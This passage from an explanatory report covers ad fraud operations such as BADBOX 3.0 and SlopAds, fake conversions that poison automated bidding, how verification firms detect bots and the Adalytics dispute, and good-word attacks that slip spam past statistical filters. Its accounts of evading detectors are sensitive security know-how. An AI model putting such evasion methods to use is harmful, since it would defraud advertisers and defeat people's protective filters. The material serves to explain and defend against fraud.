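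Because of this selectivity, the operators earned nothing from people who found the apps on their own, so the number of phones that took part in the fraud must be smaller than the 38 million downloads suggest. The operators also couldn't hide the ad requests, because they had to request ads to earn money from them. HUMAN's researchers noticed odd patterns in ad traffic and traced them to websites that promoted the apps and shared a control server. They found more than 300 such domains, which suggests that the operators planned more apps. HUMAN sells protection against this kind of fraud, and the volume figures are its own. Google removed all the listed apps, which supports the finding that they broke the rules but doesn't confirm the volume.

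Website owners can also choose which visitors see ads. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight on H96 devices, a line of cheap TV boxes whose apps made them click on ads on websites full of machine-written articles. The boxes identified themselves as phones, and the sites showed ads only to visitors that matched this false phone profile. An advertiser's employee who visited one of the sites on an office computer would have seen a blog with no ads.

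### Home connections for rent

Fraudsters no longer have to infect devices themselves to get residential IP addresses. They can use residential proxy networks, which relay customers' traffic through home internet connections, sometimes without the subscribers' knowledge. BADBOX, a family of frauds run on cheap Android devices, both used and supplied such connections. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Exposes BADBOX 2.0 Scheme* (2025) reported more than a million infected devices, up from 74,000 in the original 2023 scheme. Later counts put BADBOX 2.0 at more than 10 million devices.

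The company disclosed a successor in *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0, an Ad Fraud Operation* (November 2026). The report says the boxes came with the malicious software preinstalled. They played ads in a hidden window and passed them off as running in well-known streaming apps, and 11 proxy networks rented out the boxes' internet connections. The owner and the fraudster therefore shared an IP address, so a buyer who blocked it would have lost a real viewer along with the fake one.

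Other features of the traffic looked less natural. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners’ home internet* (2026) reports that, for one of the imitated apps, about 80% of the American requests came through residential proxies. A few cheap device models sent nearly all their requests in the name of one family of apps, while owners of ordinary devices use many different apps. Where the imitated apps had public lists of authorised sellers, the sellers offering these requests were not on them. Google and White Ops had also found unauthorised sellers in 3ve, where they offered more than 80% of the requests in early 2018.

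Some fraudsters fake requests for TV ads without using a TV. In NewsJunkie, which HUMAN Security (2026) disclosed in July, sellers created requests on servers and filled in the details of household TVs that were not playing anything. Buyers can detect this by checking where a request comes from, so a more evasive version sent the forged TV data through residential addresses. Many TV ads also run without the JavaScript that measurement companies use to examine a web browser, so buyers have less to check than the buyers Methbot deceived.

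BADBOX 3.0 generated about 40 billion bid requests a day at its peak, more than any other publicly disclosed ad fraud. As with Methbot, it is hard to infer the operators' revenue from the number of requests. In an illustration from Digiday's *The Rundown*, they would have taken about $600,000 a day if buyers had filled 0.5% of the requests and paid $3 per thousand impressions. Some of Digiday's sources guessed millions a day, and HUMAN could not give a figure.

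### How fake customers attract real money

In all these frauds the advertiser pays for a fake view or click. It can lose more if its software then learns from the fake activity. Many advertisers let software set their bids and divide their budgets according to past results, usually measured in conversions, which are actions the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a request for a quote. Google's *About Smart Bidding* explains that its automated bidding uses machine learning and some of its strategies need a minimum number of past conversions to work well.

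When the software has few results to learn from, each one carries a lot of weight. *Optimizing Cost per Click for Digital Advertising Campaigns* (2021) works through the case of an ad placement with 100 impressions and one click. The method steadies its estimate by adding a typical record for the campaign, in this case 1 click in 1,000 impressions:

(1 + 1) / (100 + 1,000) = 0.18%.

That is nearly twice the typical rate of 0.1%, so the software makes a very high bid for the placement in the next round. A single fake click from a bot can therefore attract that bid. The method lowers the bid again if the placement performs badly, but a fraudster can keep the bot clicking.

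Sales are rarer than clicks, which makes them harder to learn from. *Adaptive Budget Optimization for Multichannel Advertising Using Combinatorial Bandits* (2025) describes budget software that therefore weights clicks by the conversion rate of the past seven days. With such a method, a burst of fake conversions on Monday would still make clicks look valuable on Friday.

In an invented example, an insurer pays $1 a click on two websites and counts every completed quote form as a conversion. It spends $6,000 a day, at first split equally between the sites. After that, its software divides each day's budget in proportion to the number of forms each site produced the day before. On site A, 1,000 clicks produce 20 forms, all from people. On site B, where most of the clicks come from bots, 1,000 clicks produce 5 real forms and 35 fake ones. A customer therefore seems to cost $25 on site B and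 $50 on site A, but a real customer from site B costs $200.

| Day | Spent on A | Spent on B | Forms recorded | Cost per recorded form | Real forms | Cost per real form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 180 | $33 | 75 | $80 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 | 200 | $30 | 60 | $100 |
| 3 | $1,200 | $4,800 | 216 | $28 | 48 | $125 |

By the third day, the insurer's reports show that the cost per form has fallen by a sixth, but the cost per real form has risen by more than half. The owner of site B earns 60% more than on the first day without increasing the number of bots per thousand clicks. Real bidding software is less crude, and an insurer that phoned the people on the forms would soon notice a problem. If the insurer counted only signed policies, the software would favour site A.

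A fake form is input manipulation when it is submitted, and it becomes data poisoning once the bidding software learns from it. The fraudster need not intend the poisoning. According to Polygraph, a company that sells click-fraud detection, bots fake conversions to avoid suspicion. A site whose visitors click on thousands of ads but never buy or sign up for anything looks suspicious, so the bots occasionally fill in a form or put something in a shopping cart, which costs nothing. The same fake form can therefore help a bot get past a fraud detector and also mislead a bidding model.

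The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for how much damage it does is thin. A short search found no peer-reviewed study or platform data that measured it, only reports from agencies and vendors. Clixtell's *Spam Leads from Google Ads* (2026) warns that automated bidding can learn from spam sign-ups and look for more of the same. *How to Protect Smart Bidding From Spam Conversions in Google Ads*, by Bharadwaj of Optmyzr, which sells ad management software, repeats an agency's account of a housing development that gained about 50 conversions overnight when a bot found one of its search terms. The account shows that fake conversions get into the records, but not how the bidding software responded or what that cost.

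### AI agents with shopping carts

In Digiday's *Marketers face dilemma around rising bot and AI web traffic*, published in 2026, agencies complained about the effect of bots on retargeting, the practice of showing ads to people who have already visited a shop's website. A bot that visits the shop can be added to the retargeting list, and the shop then pays to advertise to it elsewhere. David Dweck, president of the agency GoFish, said that bot traffic to its online retail clients had grown by an average of 80% in a year. He said the data behind retargeting "got muddied, or poisoned" for the affected clients, and the advertising cost of each new customer briefly jumped.

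Dweck said that AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on websites by themselves, had made the problem worse. Older filters look for bots that open a page and leave at once. An agent can put goods in a cart or subscribe to a newsletter, so it can look like an interested shopper. GoFish's clients responded by retargeting a narrower group of visitors, which raised the average price per thousand impressions by 20%. Some stopped retargeting and moved that spending to social platforms.

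Three more buyers told Digiday of similar problems, and Nola Ladd of the agency Collective Measures said three of her clients had been affected. But Megan Herling of LERMA/, another agency, blamed the decline of retargeting on privacy changes as well as bots. None of them published figures, which would have strengthened the evidence, and none separated the effect of AI agents from that of ordinary bots.

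A full cart doesn't prove fraud either, because someone may have asked an AI assistant to compare pillows and add the best one. Chad Keller, co-founder of the pillow company Mellow Sleep, said that visitors sent by AI assistants bought several times as often as the site's average visitor, and that blocking every non-human agent would cost the company more than it saved. The British retailer John Lewis saw the share of its web visits that came from AI searches rise from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, and it wants more of these visits.

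An agent shopping for a real buyer can mislead a shop's advertising software without anyone intending it. If the agent fills carts at five shops and buys from one, the other four may pay to show it ads that no person will see. Mallory Beck of the agency Lighthouse Creative advised advertisers to be stricter about which actions they treat as signs of interest. A completed purchase is harder to fake than a newsletter sign-up, but Colin Maduzia of the agency RPA said that the growth in bot traffic was also bringing more fraudulent orders.

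## How ad buyers check for bots, and how well the checks work

Most large advertisers leave bot detection to verification companies, such as HUMAN Security, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). Some brands say they spend millions of dollars a year keeping their ads away from bots, according to *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025), a study by Adalytics, a company that analyses where ads end up. The verification companies use lists of known bots, compare a browser's description of itself with its behaviour, and analyse statistics on large numbers of visits. Buyers can also check whether the seller had the right to sell the ad space.

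### Known bots and data centres

The simplest check is to look the visitor up in lists of known browsers and bots. Every browser sends a line of text, called the user agent, that names the browser and the operating system. Crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically, give their own names there if their operators aren't disguising them. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, publishes one list of valid browsers and another of known bots. A company that follows its procedure counts only visitors whose user agents match the first list, then removes any that also match the second. The Trustworthy Accountability Group keeps a list of data-centre IP addresses for the same purpose.

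The crawler run by HTTP Archive, a non-profit project that loads millions of pages a month to record how websites are built, should fail both tests. Its user agent contains "PTST", which has been on the bot list since 2013, and it runs in Google's data centres, whose addresses Google publishes.

Lists stop crawlers that identify themselves and fraudsters who don't hide their servers, but not bots that send an ordinary browser's user agent from a home connection, as Kovter's infected computers did. URLScan.io, a scanner that visits suspicious pages so that security researchers can inspect them, usually gives its user agent as Chrome. According to DoubleVerify (2025), one user agent it often sends is the fifth most common in the world, so a buyer who blocked it would lose many real viewers. Data-centre lists can also block real people who use VPNs, which route their traffic through a computer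 elsewhere, often in a data centre.

### Claims and behaviour

A consistency check compares what a browser reports about itself with other evidence. If a browser identifies itself as Safari on an iPhone, a script can test whether the device has a touchscreen, whether the screen is a size that Apple sells, and whether the clock fits the location of the IP address. The Media Rating Council, a US non-profit that sets standards for measuring audiences and accredits companies that pass its audits, requires some checks of this type. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) tells companies to look for contradictions between a browser's details and the transaction, and not to count ads that supposedly appeared on a device that can't display images.

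These checks work best against software that imitates a browser, because the fraudster has to make up every detail the software reports. Methbot's programmers, for example, misspelt "Mozilla". The checks are weaker against a real browser controlled by a program. URLScan.io uses a headless browser, which has no visible window but loads pictures and runs scripts as a normal browser does. DoubleVerify says this browser often runs with an add-on that hides the remaining signs of automation, though the company claims it can still detect the browser. A bot on an infected home computer has a genuine operating system, clock and connection. Consistency checks also can't catch people who are paid to click on ads, because both the people and their browsers are genuine.

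A script can examine a browser only after the page or the ad has started to load. While the buyer's software is deciding whether to bid, it can compare only the fields of the bid request, which the seller's side filled in.

### Patterns across many visits

Some bots look normal individually but stand out when many are examined together. The Media Rating Council's standard lists simple tests for this, such as checking the speed of transactions, repeated transactions, the intervals between them, and outliers.

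Suppose that 4% of a news site's American visitors normally arrive between 2 and 5 in the morning. A bot that runs at a constant rate makes an eighth of its visits, or 12.5%, in those three hours. Among 10,000 visits from people, an analyst would expect about 400 in that period. The usual random variation (one standard deviation) is

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20.

If all 10,000 visits came from the bot, about 1,250 would fall in those hours, which chance can't explain. In a sample of 20 visits, the analyst would expect about one in those hours if the visitors were all people and two or three if the visits all came from the bot, a difference too small to act on. Real visits also vary more than this formula assumes, for instance when a big story breaks overnight.

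The check can therefore catch bots on real home computers if enough of them behave alike. The infected TV boxes, for example, stood out because they nearly always imitated the same family of apps. A fraudster can avoid the check by spreading a small number of visits over many sites, or by copying the pattern of real visits, as Methbot's operators tried to do with the locations of their IP addresses.

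Statistics also don't show which views are fake when a person and a bot share a computer. The Media Rating Council wants companies to remove the bot's views and try to keep the person's. It lets them set a rule based on the share of a device's activity that is invalid, if they can show an auditor that the rule keeps errors low. Such a rule excludes some real views from badly infected computers and counts some fake views from mildly infected ones.

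Verification companies also use machine learning to combine many weak signals. HUMAN, in marketing quoted by Adalytics, advertises up to 2,500 signals and more than 350 algorithms for each decision. The Media Rating Council requires companies that use such models to test them on data kept out of training and to update them regularly. It also recommends that people review the cases where the models are weakest. These measures guard against models that only memorise old bots, but they can't supply examples of bots that nobody has found.

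### Authorised sellers

Methbot and 3ve sold ad space on counterfeit pages of famous sites, and buyers had no simple way to check whether a seller was connected to the real site. The IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt in 2017 so that buyers could check this easily. Ads.txt covers only the seller, so it does not show whether a visitor is a bot.

A publisher posts a text file called ads.txt on its website. Each line gives an exchange, the seller's account number there, and whether the account belongs to the publisher or to a reseller. Suppose a newspaper's file contains the line "exchange.example, 1234, DIRECT". If a bid request offers space on the newspaper's site through that exchange but gives account 9999, the buyer's software finds no matching line and can refuse to bid. A fraudster can't get around this by giving account 1234, because the exchange would then pay the newspaper. He also can't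 add his own account to the file without breaking into the newspaper's website.

The exchange publishes the companion file, sellers.json. It lists the accounts the exchange pays, usually names the business behind each, and shows whether that business owns the ad space or sells it for others. A buyer can use it to notice, for example, that an account the newspaper marked as its own belongs to a company unknown to the newspaper.

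Neither file helps when bots visit a real website, because the seller is authorised and only the visitor is fake. A fraudster who owns a website can also write its ads.txt. The operators of SlopAds sent their hidden browsers to game and news sites they owned, where they could have authorised any account. An authorised reseller can also mix fake requests with real ones. Ads.txt has no effect if the buyer doesn't check it.

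*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) tracked the standard for 15 months. Over 60% of the popular publishers studied had adopted it, and exchanges and advertisers generally seemed to respect it. But major exchanges still bought unauthorised impressions, and many of the files contained errors. The study measured how widely companies used ads.txt, not how much fraud it prevented. The 3ve operation gives some idea of its possible effect. In early 2018, unauthorised sellers offered more than 80% of 3ve's bid requests. A buyer who checked every request could have refused those, but up to a fifth of the requests would have passed.

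### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The industry sorts the invalid traffic these checks find into two categories defined by the Media Rating Council. General invalid traffic is traffic that a company can identify with lists or other standard checks. It includes traffic from declared crawlers, known data centres and browsers that can't display images. Sophisticated invalid traffic is traffic that a company can identify only with advanced analysis, evidence from several sources or a lot of human work. It includes traffic from infected computers and from bots that pose as people, as well as falsified clicks and false website names.

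The council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intention to deceive. For example, HTTP Archive's crawler loads web pages to record them, but an ad it loads is still invalid because no person could see it. Accredited companies have to remove general invalid traffic from their counts. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic is optional, though the council strongly encourages it and accredits it separately.

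The council expects to reclassify some sophisticated invalid traffic as general when the industry develops standard lists for it. A company can also put the same bot in both categories. In its response to Adalytics, DoubleVerify says it often classifies URLScan.io as sophisticated because the scanner hides what it is. But when DoubleVerify checked particular ads that URLScan.io had loaded, it classified nearly 80% of them as general invalid traffic and called that the appropriate label. A company's published rate for either category depends partly on choices like this one.

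### Before the bid or after the ad

With pre-bid filtering, the buyer refuses to bid when a request looks like a bot's, so the ad never runs. The verification company supplies a list of IP addresses, user agents and device numbers that it has seen bots use, and the buying platform checks each request against this list before bidding. With filtering after serving, the ad runs and a script in it collects evidence. If the verification company decides that the visitor was a bot, it deducts the view from its count. The Media Rating Council gives companies up to 14 days after a campaign ends to make some of the harder deductions.

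Deducting bot impressions saves the advertiser money only if the bill is based on the corrected count. Suppose an advertiser buys a million impressions at $5 per thousand, and 20,000 of them go to bots. If the bill uses the verification company's count of 980,000, the advertiser pays $4,900. If it uses the platform's own count, the advertiser pays $5,000 and has to claim $100 back.

The council nonetheless requires filtering after the ad is served but not before the bid, mainly because blocking teaches fraudsters how the detector works. A fraudster can send two versions of a bot, see which one receives ads, and keep that version. The worry is realistic, since Zhukov and Ovsyannikov both checked what security companies had flagged. If the company instead serves the ad and deducts the view later, it's harder for the fraudster to tell which version failed. A compromise is to judge the request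 invalid before the bid but serve the ad anyway.

The argument is much weaker for crawlers that identify themselves. Blocking "PTST" reveals nothing, because the whole industry has access to the list and HTTP Archive isn't trying to avoid detection. The IAB Tech Lab's auction rules recommend that exchanges withhold requests from known bots and that buyers not bid on them. The Media Rating Council agrees in its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) that platforms can use the public lists at little risk. It is more concerned about verification companies' combined verdicts, which mix the public lists with secret methods.

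### What Adalytics found

To measure a detector's errors, a researcher needs to know which visitors were bots. Adalytics solved this by studying only bots. It collected more than seven years of records from three crawlers, which had together visited more than two million websites, and looked for ads that had loaded during their visits.

| Crawler | Purpose | Announces itself | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
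| HTTP Archive | Recording how websites are built | Yes | Google's data centres |
| An unnamed company's crawler | Harmless, according to Adalytics | No | Data centres, sometimes home connections |
| URLScan.io | Inspecting suspicious pages | Usually not | Data centres, sometimes VPNs or home connections |

The study, published in March 2025, found ads from thousands of advertisers, including Procter & Gamble, the US Navy and the government's health insurance website. Many of the ads had passed through exchanges and buying platforms that had announced partnerships with HUMAN to keep bots out.

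Adalytics could also calculate an error rate for one IAS product, a tool for publishers that classifies each website visitor as a bot or a human. The crawlers had saved the tool's results with the rest of each page. The tool had labelled HTTP Archive's declared crawler as human 17% of the time according to the study's summary, or 16% according to its results section. It had labelled undeclared bots as human 77% of the time. The 77% figure comes from URLScan.io's visits to just over 1,200 websites between 2019 and 2024, so it describes one scanner on a small part of the sample.

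The lower figure is more damaging because HTTP Archive's crawler could have been caught by searching its user agent for a four-letter string, whereas URLScan.io makes some effort to look like a person. HTTP Archive visited the Washington Post's site every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and IAS labelled the crawler as human in 22 of those 32 months. A tool that checked the user agent would have given the same answer every month, so something other than the bot's disguise must have caused the errors.

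IAS sometimes classified the same visitor as both a bot and a human during one visit. When the URLScan.io bot opened a Reuters page in May 2024, IAS classified it 17 times, nine times as a bot and eight times as a human. An error rate therefore depends partly on whether one counts visits or classifications. In other cases, IAS recognised the bot but the ad still ran. On TripAdvisor's Singapore site in April 2023, IAS labelled URLScan.io as a bot, but it still received an Air New Zealand ad. The ad's code suggested that the airline was paying IAS to help it avoid suspicious traffic.

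Some publishers blocked the user agent that HTTP Archive's crawler declares. Adalytics gave an ordinary browser that user agent and visited a number of news sites. Reuters, the Wall Street Journal and several Arena Group sites blocked the browser, while the Washington Post, the New York Times and USA Today showed it ads.

### Possible explanations

In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* (2025), people in the industry, most of them speaking anonymously, offered several reasons why the bots had received ads. A bid request doesn't have to include the user agent. If the exchange leaves it out, or the buying platform doesn't compare it with the list, a pre-bid filter can't find "PTST". That could explain some of the ads, but not the wrong results from IAS's tool, which ran on the page and could read the user agent directly.

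A former IAS employee said the company had run its bot detection on only half of the traffic. The Media Rating Council says none of the detection services it audits use sampling, but it had not audited the publisher tool. Others suggested that companies let some bots through on purpose to collect examples for training their models. One bot detection expert rejected both explanations because the errors had continued for more than three years, and called the problem "a detection failure."

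Outdated IP address tables may explain why some ads reach undeclared bots. URLScan.io received a Hershey's ad aimed at people in Wilmington, Delaware, while using an IP address in Australia. The address had last belonged to an American location almost three years earlier. Platforms may also hesitate to block every data centre because they fear losing people who use VPNs, but HTTP Archive doesn't share its addresses with a VPN, so blocking them wouldn't exclude VPN users.

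### What the study leaves open

All three crawlers were harmless, and their operators earned nothing from the ads. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well the companies detect fraudsters who try to avoid detection. The two tasks use different methods, so a company that misses honest crawlers because it is careless about checking visitors against lists might still be good at finding infected computers.

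Adalytics describes a rougher test from 2016, in which the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought a website, filled it with stolen articles, installed the code of several verification companies and paid for bot traffic. He reported that IAS recognised 17% of the traffic as bots. The seller told him that this was a lucky result and that the usual figure was about 5%. The test involved one website and is now ten years old, but it gives some evidence about bots meant to deceive.

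Adalytics also didn't establish who had paid for each ad. It said that some clients' logs and invoices suggested charges for ads shown to declared bots, but those records are private, and the crawlers' data doesn't include bills. Adalytics explicitly made no claim about how much money was lost or which company was at fault.

We also can't calculate how often filtering failed from the ads alone, because they don't include the ads that filters blocked. Thousands of ads could represent a large share of the bots' visits or a very small one. The error rates for IAS's tool don't have this problem, because Adalytics had both the tool's right answers and its wrong ones.

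### The replies

The Media Rating Council responded on 11 April 2025 that Adalytics had left out the parts of the council's standard that cover pre-bid filtering, and that an ad reaching a bot doesn't show that a detector failed. HUMAN and DoubleVerify advise the platforms before the bid, but the platforms decide whether to serve the ad. The council also said it had accredited neither IAS's pre-bid product nor the publisher tool behind the 17% and 77% figures.

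The reply is convincing about the rules but less useful about whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots, which is what they care about. The council had not tested each of Adalytics' examples, and it says it has no insight into billing. Its audits can show that a company deducts known bots from its counts, but not that anyone returned the money. Refunds may also be incomplete. Jay Friedman, who runs the ad agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that verification companies might return their own fees, but that this wouldn't cover the cost of the media and data.

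DoubleVerify had replied four days earlier, with more detail. It counted 115 examples in the study and checked them against its own records.

| Result of DoubleVerify's check | Examples |
|---|---|
| No sign of DoubleVerify's code | 62 |
| Too old for its records | 10 |
| Found, and deducted after serving | 43 |

Over 90% of the examples came from URLScan.io, although Adalytics called its work the largest analysis of *declared* bots in advertising. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify, "Our scanner does not announce itself, that would defeat the purpose of the tool." Adalytics says in its description of the data that URLScan.io doesn't always identify itself, but readers can easily lose track of this among the later examples.

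DoubleVerify also disputed Adalytics' reading of the labels as signs that advertisers were paying for bot avoidance. It said a buying platform had written the labels, and that in at least one case the advertiser hadn't switched the service on. This weakens the Navy and Air New Zealand examples, where the labels were the main evidence that a filter should have been working.

The 43 matches support DoubleVerify's claim that it corrects its counts afterwards. They provide no evidence that its pre-bid filter works, since all 43 ads reached a bot. DoubleVerify says the filter was often unavailable or switched off, for instance in test campaigns. It also says the filter reduces known bots from somewhat under 1% of impressions to under 0.03%. That would be a good result, but the figures come from the company's own data and concern the bots that are easiest to find.

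### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in a federal court in Maryland in 2025, alleging that the Adalytics study falsely implied that DoubleVerify's services were ineffective and that its customers regularly paid for ads shown to bots. Adalytics replied that it had examined only pre-bid services and had never said that DoubleVerify's customers paid for particular ads, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* (2026).

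On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang let most of DoubleVerify's case against Adalytics proceed, including the claims of false advertising and defamation. He dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, but allowed DoubleVerify to revise it. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he did not decide whether DoubleVerify's filters work or whether Adalytics misled anyone.

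Chuang had doubts about parts of DoubleVerify's case, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). Most of the statements at issue were not alleged to be literally false. DoubleVerify itself said its pre-bid service stops 99% of general invalid traffic, conceding that some gets through. The defamation claim therefore rests on what the study implied. Chuang gave weight to the sentence about clients' invoices, which a reader could take to refer to DoubleVerify. He found that the study's general disclaimers did not specifically rule out that reading.

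He also noted that DoubleVerify hadn't alleged that many of its customers buy ads with pre-bid filtering switched off. The number who do also matters to the technical dispute. Adalytics assumed that an ad with DoubleVerify's name in its code should have had the filter's protection. That is probably right if few customers switch the filter off, but if many do, most of the examples don't show how well it works.

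To win its false advertising claim, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the study to promote its own products. The two companies compete for advertisers' money, so each benefits if advertisers doubt the other's figures.

### Why nobody knows the total

Published estimates of ad fraud vary widely. For 2026, one vendor reports that 5.58% of clicks are fraudulent, and another reports that 40% of traffic is invalid. Both could be accurate, because they count different things.

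Suppose a website receives 10,000 visits, 4,000 from bots and 6,000 from people. The site recognises 3,800 of the bots, mostly crawlers that identify themselves as bots, and shows them no ads. The other 200 bots and the 6,000 people see one ad each. If people click on 1% of the ads they see and bots on 2%, the site records 60 human clicks and 4 from bots. Bots then account for 40% of the visits, 3.2% of the ad views and 6.3% of the clicks. A vendor could truthfully publish any of these percentages as the site's rate of invalid traffic, but only the last two involve ads that somebody might pay for.

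Real figures follow a similar pattern.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai, 2024, quoted by Adalytics | Web traffic from bots of all kinds | 42% |
| Arena Group, in its answers to Adalytics | Bot and data-centre traffic to its sites | 25–30%, at times over 40% |
| DoubleVerify | Ad impressions from declared bots and known data centres | Well below 1% |

The Arena Group says it blocks ads for roughly 40% of its traffic, so ads there should reach far fewer bots than visit its sites.

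Estimates of bot traffic also depend on which advertisers are sampled. A company that sells click protection sees the traffic of its customers, who may have bought the product because they already had a problem with bots. A company that works with large brands on well-known sites sees cleaner traffic. In a 2017 Association of National Advertisers study of 49 advertisers, cited by Adalytics, one advertiser had reportedly shown 37% of its campaign to bots. An average that included this advertiser would be quite different from one that left it out.

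Detectors also make mistakes, and these can be larger than the quantity they are supposed to measure. If p is the true share of bots, t the share of bots that a detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, the detector reports

m = t × p + f × (1 − p),

and the true share is

p = (m − f) / (t − f).

A reported bot rate of 5.58% can correspond to different true rates, depending on the detector's errors. If the detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people, the true rate is 5.1%. If it wrongly flags 5% of people instead, the true rate is only 0.7%, and most of those flagged as bots are people. If it flags no people but catches only 17% of bots, as IAS did in Dhar's test, the true rate is 33%.

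Vendors seldom publish t and f, and they have reasons to prefer certain results. A high estimate of fraud helps them sell protection, and so does a low estimate of the bots that get past their own product. Exchanges also gain from a low estimate of fraud because they earn a fee on each sale. These incentives don't prove that anyone has invented a figure, since a company can get the result it prefers by choosing the definition and the sample.

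The dollar totals are even less reliable. In 2022 the Association of National Advertisers repeated an estimate by Juniper Research, a market research company, that fraud cost $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year, and would probably reach $100 billion by 2023. The World Federation of Advertisers had forecast more than $50 billion a year by 2025. These totals are even harder to check than White Ops' estimate for Methbot, which other companies could at least compare with their own records.

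Measuring how well the checks work would require a large sample of views known for certain to be from bots or from people. Adalytics had one, but only for crawlers that weren't trying to earn money. Dhar's sample covered one seller's bots on one website. No comparable sample exists for the bots that fraudsters run now. The Media Rating Council, which audits the companies that look for invalid traffic, still considers it very likely that a material amount of the sophisticated kind goes undetected.

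## Spam, malware and phishing that pass as harmless

Spam filters and malware scanners judge the content of an email or file, which the attacker wrote, whereas bot detectors mostly judge where a visit came from and how the visitor behaved. The attacker can often leave the harmful part unchanged and add harmless material until the detector's score drops below the detection threshold. Spammers were already doing this in 2004, and in 2019 two researchers did much the same to a commercial antivirus product.

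### Good words

A word-weight filter is a linear model that adds up a weight for each word in a message. It learns the weights from emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. Naive Bayes, the most popular filter of this kind in the early 2000s, compares how often a word appears in each group:

weight = ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)),

where P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of +0.69, and a word twice as common in legitimate mail has a weight of −0.69. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. "Meeting" therefore lowers the score of an advertisement for pills, even if nothing else in the email has to do with a meeting.

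Suppose the advertisement scores +4 and the filter blocks anything above 0. The spammer adds words that each have a weight of −0.3, which means they are about 1.35 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Thirteen of these words lower the score only to 0.1, but a fourteenth lowers it to −0.2, and the email reaches the inbox with the advertisement intact. Researchers call this a good word attack.

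*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows the filter's weights and each side knows what the other stands to gain. The data were 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer valued one delivered message as much as 20 word changes, so he would add at most 20 words to a message. The researchers tested an ordinary naive Bayes filter and a second filter designed to account for the spammer's changes.

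| What the spammer could do | Spam the ordinary filter missed | Spam the second filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

By adding 20 words or fewer to each, the spammer got all 481 messages past the ordinary filter. For each incoming message, the second filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This filter did about as well against the attack as the ordinary one had done before it. It also wrongly blocked no legitimate messages when the spammer added words, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two. If spammers alter everything they send, a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably innocent. The filter might therefore pass spam that a spammer hadn't altered, so its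 good results depend on a correct guess about the spammer.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammers and the filter adapt in turn, and the contest never stabilized. Once spammers overused a good word, the filter learned to associate it with spam. The spammers then stopped using the word, which made it a good word again.

### Finding the words

A real spammer doesn't know the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much this protects a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a method that chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, partly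 because users had labelled some messages incorrectly.

A spammer who can't test messages against a filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers already used them that filters had learned to treat them as signs of spam. Common English words worked, but he needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked best. Against naive Bayes, 112 words from a list based on Reuters news articles were enough, and against maximum entropy, 149 words from a list based on old internet discussion groups were enough. But he needed 735 words from the Reuters list against maximum entropy, and without testing he wouldn't know which list to use.

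A spammer with an email account at the same provider as his targets can test words by sending messages to himself. He starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The blocked version is only just over the threshold, so a single good word is often enough to get it through. He adds each dictionary word to this version in turn and keeps the words that get it delivered. With many more tests, he can also rank the good words by strength.

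| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to attack once the spammer could test words. It was more accurate partly because it gave very large weights to a few words. Its strongest good word provided 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for the strongest word in the naive Bayes filter.

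The testing is more worthwhile when the filter protects more inboxes. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

They considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can find real paragraphs that contain the words he needs. The filter could also give random wrong answers to confuse him, but he can repeat each test and take the most common answer, and the errors would also affect legitimate users.

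Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining worked. In their test, the spammer could add up to 100 words from a list of 1,000. The naive Bayes filter then let through between 63% and 87% of the spam it had previously blocked, and the maximum entropy filter let through more than 99%. Lowd and Meek retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and the filters then blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the spammer was still using the old lists, so the test does not show how a retrained filter would cope with new words. They said they assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

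### Padding a PDF file

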